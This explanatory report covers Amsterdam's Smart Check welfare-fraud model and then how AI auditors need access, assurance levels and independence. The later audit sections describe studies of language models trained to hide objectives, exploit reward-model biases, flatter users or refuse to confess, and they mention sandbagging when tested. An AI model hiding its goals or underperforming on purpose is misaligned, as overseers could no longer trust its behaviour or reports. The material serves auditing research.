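The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

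The team also measured bias in its own caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, making some records count for more than others. In an invented example, the data covers 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worthy of investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. The overall rate is 50%, so each labelled Western record gets a weight of 50/40 = 1.25 and each labelled non-Western record a weight of 50/60 ≈ 0.83. The unlabelled records get the opposite adjustment. Both groups now have a weighted rate of 50%, so the model is less likely to associate nationality, or anything that correlates with it, with being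 worthy of investigation.

This worked on past data. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The model still wrongly flagged men more often, and the journalists found that its bias against full-time parents had increased.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned in a letter that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain districts. Testing one characteristic at a time will miss this, just as it misses gaps in training data.

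### Approvals and objections

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte each approved the project. The city also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights, according to *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. According to the same entry, one investigator checks whether a flagged case merits attention, another investigates it, and an employee of a different department makes the decision.

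The entry also says the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects applications better than staff do. The city wrote this before it had any results from the pilot. Both claims remained after an update in September 2025, beside a note that the system was out of use.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and their representatives, had advised the city to stop the project. It thought processing so many people's data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables, then went ahead. The elected city council didn't hear of the project until March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

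The developers had already described a bias analysis to the Participation Council when they presented the project at the end of 2021. But most of the council's objections would have applied even if the model had been fair and accurate.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in the spring and summer of 2023, though sources give different exact dates. The city put nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The journalists report that the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, but they don't give the number. It was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating, so the 20% advantage from internal testing had disappeared.

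The pattern of mistakes had reversed as well.

| | Wrong flags by nationality | Wrong flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More often Dutch | More often women |
| First model, past applications | More often non-Dutch (30%) | More often men (14%) |
| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | More often men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | More often Dutch | More often women (22%) |

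The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, a site that publishes research about the city, is more favorable. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is better supported. It rests on totals that the city calculated and the journalists published, and if a model flags more people with about the same success rate, it must wrongly flag more people. The comparison with caseworkers is still rough, because Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model.

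It may be fair to call the bias results "inconclusive". Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men (10%) and 98 of the 800 women (12.25%). Women would be wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but the gap of 2.25 percentage points is smaller than its 95% margin of error of about 3.1 points, so chance alone could explain it. If wrongful flags were twice as common in both groups, the relative difference would still be 22%, but the gap would be just outside the margin of error.

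### Why the earlier tests missed this

The model probably flagged too many applications because more than half of its training records were "investigation worthy", a much higher share than among ordinary applications. A model that flags 70% of the applications that need investigating and 30% of those that don't would make 350 correct flags and 150 wrong ones in 1,000 records if 500 needed investigating. In 1,000 ordinary applications, if 70 needed investigating, it would make 49 correct flags and 279 wrong ones. The pilot's results were less extreme, but Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

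A higher threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction, and the journalists could not explain it either. Chance may account for some of the change. Applicants in the summer of 2023 may also have differed from those in 2021 in ways that the 15 features did not capture. Reweighting balances the training records, but it can't guarantee the same balance among new applicants.

In the pilot, the model erred in the same direction as the caseworkers had. A third possibility is that some of this pattern may have come from the investigators who checked the flags, since whether a flag counted as wrong depended on their judgement. The city could have tested this by having two investigators judge the same cases without knowing who the applicants were.

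### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months of testing. That could well have settled the question, since three times as many applications would cut the margin of error in the example above from 3.1 points to 1.8. It would also have exposed more people to needless investigations.

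In an October 2023 letter to the local audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city's executive accepted a recommendation to discuss with the city council how much certainty to seek in ruling out bias. The audit office had found that the city's framework for managing algorithms gave enough attention to 49 of 61 relevant risks. The letter does not mention Smart Check.

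In early November, de Zwart advised the city to end the project, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended it later that month. He later told the city council that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" continuing with a biased algorithm. The council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the checks fail or succeed?

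Lighthouse Reports is more pessimistic in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, its summary of the investigation, which says that Amsterdam followed every piece of advice about responsible AI and the system still failed. De Zwart also said that the city had used all the recommended tools but had still gone ahead with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. In June 2026 Amnesty International went further and called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, as van Trigt (2026) reported in the Dutch magazine Binnenlands Bestuur.

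On the other view, assurance worked as it should. The city said in advance what it would measure, tried the model on a limited scale, got a bad result and stopped. Without the pilot, a 20% gain in accuracy, a successful bias correction and three approvals would have given the city good reason to put the model into full use.

The second view is more convincing about the pilot than about the earlier checks, which had all supported going ahead. Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's own figures, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process, but had postponed it several times by the time the journalists published their story.

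An audit of the training data could have found the most useful warning before anyone built a model, because comparing "more than 50%" with "around 7%" takes no special tools. It could also have shown that the labels were subjective, by giving two caseworkers the same set of old files and counting how often they disagreed. It could not have predicted that the model would err against women in 2023.

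Because the model was readable, a person could see why a particular applicant scored 0.60. The journalists used it to build an imaginary applicant and see how she would score. But someone can understand exactly how the model calculated 0.60 and still not know whether an investigation of that applicant will find anything.

Legal review could establish whether the city had a proper basis for using the data, whether people made the final decisions, and whether the intrusion was proportionate. Legal review alone can sometimes stop a system, as it did in 2020 when a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, breached the right to private life. For Smart Check, the official reviewers and the Participation Council disagreed about whether the project was justified. Measuring error rates could inform that dispute but not settle it.

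Only the pilot could show how the model performed on new applicants, and even that evidence covers a few months in one city. It does not show how often reweighting fails, or whether a hiring model would fail in the same way. There are few other cases to compare it with. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service based on five years of real decisions, notes that researchers have published comparatively few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use. Smart Check is also unusual because Amsterdam handed over its code when asked, and cities with worse systems may be less willing to do that.

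## How much access and independence does an auditor need?

The journalists who examined Smart Check had the city's model and documentation, but they relied on city staff to run tests on applicants' records. An auditor of the CV screener would have to agree on similar terms with the provider. How much access the auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. The auditor needs the data file to count the women in the training data, but only a working copy of the system to find out whether a career gap lowered a score. Even with full access, an auditor cannot show that a system has no hidden faults.

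Independence is a separate problem from access. An auditor who has seen everything may still hesitate to report a serious fault in a product if the company that makes it is paying for the audit and might hire the auditor again.

### What each kind of access can support

With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's parameters and internal activity, and train the model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documents and the company's own test results. The table separates data and code from records and staff because a company may hand over its files without letting anyone question its employees.

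| Access | A claim it can support about the CV screener | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Swapping male and female names on these 2,000 CVs changed 14 decisions | How the system treats CVs that nobody submitted |
| Internal parameters | The model's internal representation of sex affected its scores for these CVs | Where the model learned this, and whether the provider knew |
| Training data and code | Women sent 24% of the applications for software jobs in this file | Whether the provider trained the product on this file and nothing else |
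| Company records and staff | The provider's testers reported a fault in May, and managers released the system in June without fixing it | Anything that people left out of the records or kept from the auditor |

Intermediate forms of access are called grey-box. For example, an auditor might see the probability a language model assigns to each word, but not the model's parameters.

An auditor does not need the model's parameters to check any of the employer's three claims. The parameters matter more for broader claims, such as that the model does not use applicants' sex in any way.

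### Why queries alone may not be enough

Suppose the CV screener rejects anyone who mentions a particular trade union, which one CV in 100,000 does. An auditor who submits 3,000 CVs chosen at random has a 97% chance of missing the problem. Queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can show that there are no failures. This is the core of Casper and colleagues' argument against relying on black-box access.

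An auditor with the parameters can search for failures more efficiently. For a model that classifies images, software can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output, then make the changes that push the model towards a mistake. This is harder with text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Even so, researchers found some of the most effective attacks on two older commercial models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, by using such methods on models with public parameters and then trying the results on the commercial ones.

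The auditor can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If a separate program cannot work out the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity, the chatbot is probably not tailoring its answers to them. An auditor could run the same test for applicants' sex in the CV screener, although a better program might detect information that the auditor's program missed.

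An auditor who can only query a system also has to test it as a single unit. If the provider has placed a filter after a biased model, the auditor sees only the filtered scores and can't tell what would happen if the filter broke. Someone with the code could test the two separately.

The strongest reply is that black-box tests have their own advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence of how the specific system under examination behaves. An auditor who had only the parameters and documents could easily miss a fault in the software that reads PDFs. The same black-box test also works on any type of model. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum need not be enough.

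Companies reasonably worry that deeper access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their programs on the company's servers without copying the parameters. Auditors could first develop those programs on a mock version of the model. They could also work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities, under confidentiality agreements like those that bind financial auditors. An audit report should state what access the auditor had, because "we found no bias" means much less after 3,000 queries than after six months with the data and code.

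### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. One group trained the model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model using behavioural tests, tools for examining its internal activity, and analysis of its training data.

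*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

That is a good reason to ask for training data, but four teams are too few to show how much difference access makes. The data may also have been unusually revealing, because somebody had deliberately trained the objective into the model. If an unwanted preference passed between models through sequences of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments, someone reading the data would find much less evidence of it.

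Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, later built a larger test that other researchers can repeat. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

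| What the AI auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that starts many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Tools that used the model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models trained hardest not to confess. The "honesty" tool did harm because it made models report faults they did not have, which led the auditor to follow false leads.

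These results weaken the assumption that more access always produces a better audit, but they don't show that auditors can do without it. The AI auditor often had a useful clue but failed to draw the right conclusion from it, and a more capable auditor might have succeeded. The successful black-box tools also do things that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, so a provider would have to enable them. Finally, the AI auditor had no access to training data, which had helped the human teams a lot.

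A model or a company may also behave differently when it detects a test. A model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and a provider that has seen the test CVs can adjust the system until it handles them well. The auditor of the CV screener can reduce this risk by keeping the test CVs secret, mixing them with real applications, and submitting them through the employer's normal account.

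### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess, insure or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, and so have an interest in a larger market for audits.

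| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, and a little internal information | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months; some view of the model's internals, part of the training data, internal documents, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
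| 3 | Several years; full access to models and data, and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; also hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has an entirely new method of evasion or has broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

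At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor would not know whether the company had a more dangerous model it had not mentioned. At level 2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that managers had followed the release procedure for that model. This audit can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a well-organised fraud.

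Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at level 1. Most outside assessors then worked only from public information and public products. Those with more access usually had short contracts, negotiated case by case, that let the company influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some professions would not call a level 1 assessment an audit. The researchers still recommended level 1 as a starting point for all frontier AI developers, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets.

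Levels 3 and 4 are harder because the auditor must establish that nothing important is missing. An engineer can switch off a safety feature with a small change to the code, or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. One proposed check is to account for all the company's computing power. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and its records account for 6.9 million. The other 300,000 might be idle time or an undeclared training run, and the auditor needs reliable meters and logs to tell which.

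Proofs of training data could help, but they are not yet practical for the largest models. The information that would reassure an auditor is often what a company most wants to keep secret. In January, Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

The full scheme would make little sense for a company that sells CV-screening software, but the company's auditor could still borrow its most useful part, a list of what the audit took on trust. For example, the auditor might report that it counted the training applications but accepted the company's word that no others were used.

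### When a finding should lapse

An audit report can be accurate when the auditor signs it and misleading a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions behind it. If an assumption fails, the finding would automatically lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance.

Suppose an auditor finds that women pass the CV screener at 0.85 times the rate of men. That finding might hold only for version 2.1 of the model, a cut-off score of 40, and a mix of jobs similar to last year's. If the employer raises the cut-off to 45, the ratio could fall below 0.8 even with the same model. Under a scheme where findings lapse when their conditions change, the employer would have to stop quoting the 0.85 on the day it changed the cut-off. With an annual audit, the old figure could stay on the employer's website for months.

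Different facts need checking at different intervals. An auditor might review management once or twice a year, examine the system again after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor settings continuously for changes. Some certifiers already retest more than once a year. Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO* that the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company jointly offer a service that includes quarterly tests of AI agents.

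It is hard to decide which changes to a system should invalidate an audit's findings. If correcting a spelling mistake on the recruiter's screen invalidated them all, nobody would pay for an audit, but a one-line change to a language model's instructions could alter thousands of decisions. Accountants have conventions about how large an error must be before it matters to investors. AI auditors have not yet agreed on an equivalent, so each report has to define its own.

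### Who pays and who chooses

Almost everyone agrees that an auditor's fee should not depend on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for this rule to apply to evaluators who work inside AI companies. It also calls for these evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no owners, governors or other significant business in common with the companies they assess.

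An auditor paid a fixed fee still hopes to win next year's contract. In other fields, a common warning sign is that one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's income. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, a firm would need total fees of $3 million to $6 million a year for a single level 1 audit to stay within the 10% limit. Many assessors are much too small for that, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that they can easily become dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher because there are so few leading developers to audit.

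A company that chooses its own auditor can replace one it finds too strict. X, for example, changed auditors after FTI Consulting gave it negative opinions, although this doesn't prove that the opinions were the reason.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes that a federal clearinghouse, funded by fees from AI companies, accredit auditors and assign one to each audit, so that companies no longer choose their own. Auditors would then have no reason to please a client in the hope of more work. This is a better remedy than disclosure, which leaves that incentive in place. Its weakness is that companies could opt out of the fee structure, and those with problems to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

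The employer using the CV screener could choose and pay the auditor. The auditor would then be independent of the provider, but the employer might not want unfavourable findings either, because rejected applicants could use them in a discrimination claim.

### Conflicts of interest

Many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them, and some still own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, separate audits from consulting, and require a waiting period for anyone moving between an AI company and an auditor. Because experts are scarce, they would let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

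Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the industry's evaluators, thinks current practice falls well short of independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he describes the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum as closely tied to AI companies through donors and staff. His examples include the chief executive of Guidelight, who used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator might also soften a report for fear of losing access to the company's next model.

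These ties do not show that anybody has falsified a result, and a rule that excluded everyone who had worked in the industry would exclude much of the necessary expertise. But requiring evaluators to disclose a pending job offer from the company under review would exclude almost nobody. The fear of losing access is harder to remove, because only a law or a long contract could stop the company from shutting out a critical evaluator.

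Money can also influence what an auditor agrees to examine. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, notes that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessments without defining independence or the qualifications assessors need. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope that avoids the worst risks, and publish a favourable report. Desai would benefit if the rules favoured accredited firms like hers, but a buyer can check her point by looking at what a report excludes.

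### Who audits the auditors

Financial auditing has had professional exams, detailed standards and legal liability for decades. After Enron collapsed, the United States also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of audit firms. In its 2024 inspections, the board found that 39% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down from 46% the year before. The board chooses many of the riskier audits for review, so the figure doesn't represent all audits, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, the inspections show that qualified people working to established rules often sign opinions without enough evidence.

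AI audits have no comparable figure because no equivalent body inspects them. Brundage and colleagues propose creating one, with the power to withdraw an auditor's credentials. It could give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether both reached the same conclusion. If two auditors examined the same 20 systems and disagreed on eight, the result would help readers judge how far to trust either one.

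Accreditation can screen out incompetent auditors before they start. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to do this. ICAEW, whose members sell assurance, compares them in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025).

| Option | What it would check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and experience | Too few courses and qualifications; a regulated profession may be premature |
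| Process certification | One method, such as a bias audit | Cost, especially for small firms; methods may soon be out of date |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | Too few technical standards to check it against |

All of these would show that an auditor is capable of good work, but not that a particular audit was good, so inspections would still be necessary. Accreditation has made the most progress for certifiers of management systems, and UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, has been developing a scheme for those who certify against ISO/IEC 42001. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't cover whether the CV screener's scores are sound, so the employer would still have to judge for itself whether a technical auditor was competent.

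### The UK's assurance market

The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market in 2024 and valued their contribution to the economy at about £1.01 billion. It thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down, which would require growth of about 30% a year. That is a hopeful scenario rather than a forecast. The figures cover much more than independent audits, since third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the market.

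In the roadmap, the government promised a consortium to build a profession, a framework of the skills assessors need, work on what information companies should give them, and a fund for new assurance methods. The fund is worth £11 million, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). The consortium started in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. It is due to write the skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics in its first year, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). techUK, a trade body whose members include AI companies and assurance firms, leads the consortium's industry advisory group.

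More than 12,000 people already work in UK AI assurance, but the profession has no agreed skills framework and no body to set and uphold its standards. Work on a code and a skills framework was under way by September, according to techUK's *One year on*. For now, UK buyers therefore have to rely on an auditor's reputation, references and published methods.

### The case for a private audit market

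Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private auditors, commercial and non-profit, because governments may lack the staff and speed to examine AI companies themselves. Private auditors can see confidential material and publish a conclusion without revealing that material. Insurers, investors and large customers could then insist on an audit even where the law doesn't require one. The UK government adds that businesses will adopt AI more readily if they have good grounds to trust it.

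The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, also sees value in outside assessments "where appropriate", but it describes developers as bringing in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves the decision with the companies. The European think tank interface argues that the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing show why companies should not test themselves. But Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, so they are better evidence for making auditors independent than for merely hiring them.

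The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of assessment could overlook the most important risks and protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's law on hiring tools as an example of an audit requirement too narrow to change much. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote it, had cautioned in *Assessing AI* (2025) that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" so loosely that the words may lose their meaning. If that happens, a company could advertise a week of queries as an independent audit.

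Supporters of a private market accept much of this. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become box-ticking, and they oppose giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits. They would give auditors limited legal protection, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of being sued by a developer over a bad report. They also want the oversight body to have several sources of funding, transparent rules on conflicts of interest, and many board members from outside the AI and audit industries.

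Those safeguards matter more than the number of auditors. If 50 firms compete for work from companies that want a clean report, the least demanding firm may win the most business. Competition is more likely to improve audits if buyers can see how much access each auditor had, what it examined and how much the client paid it, and if an inspector sometimes repeats the work.
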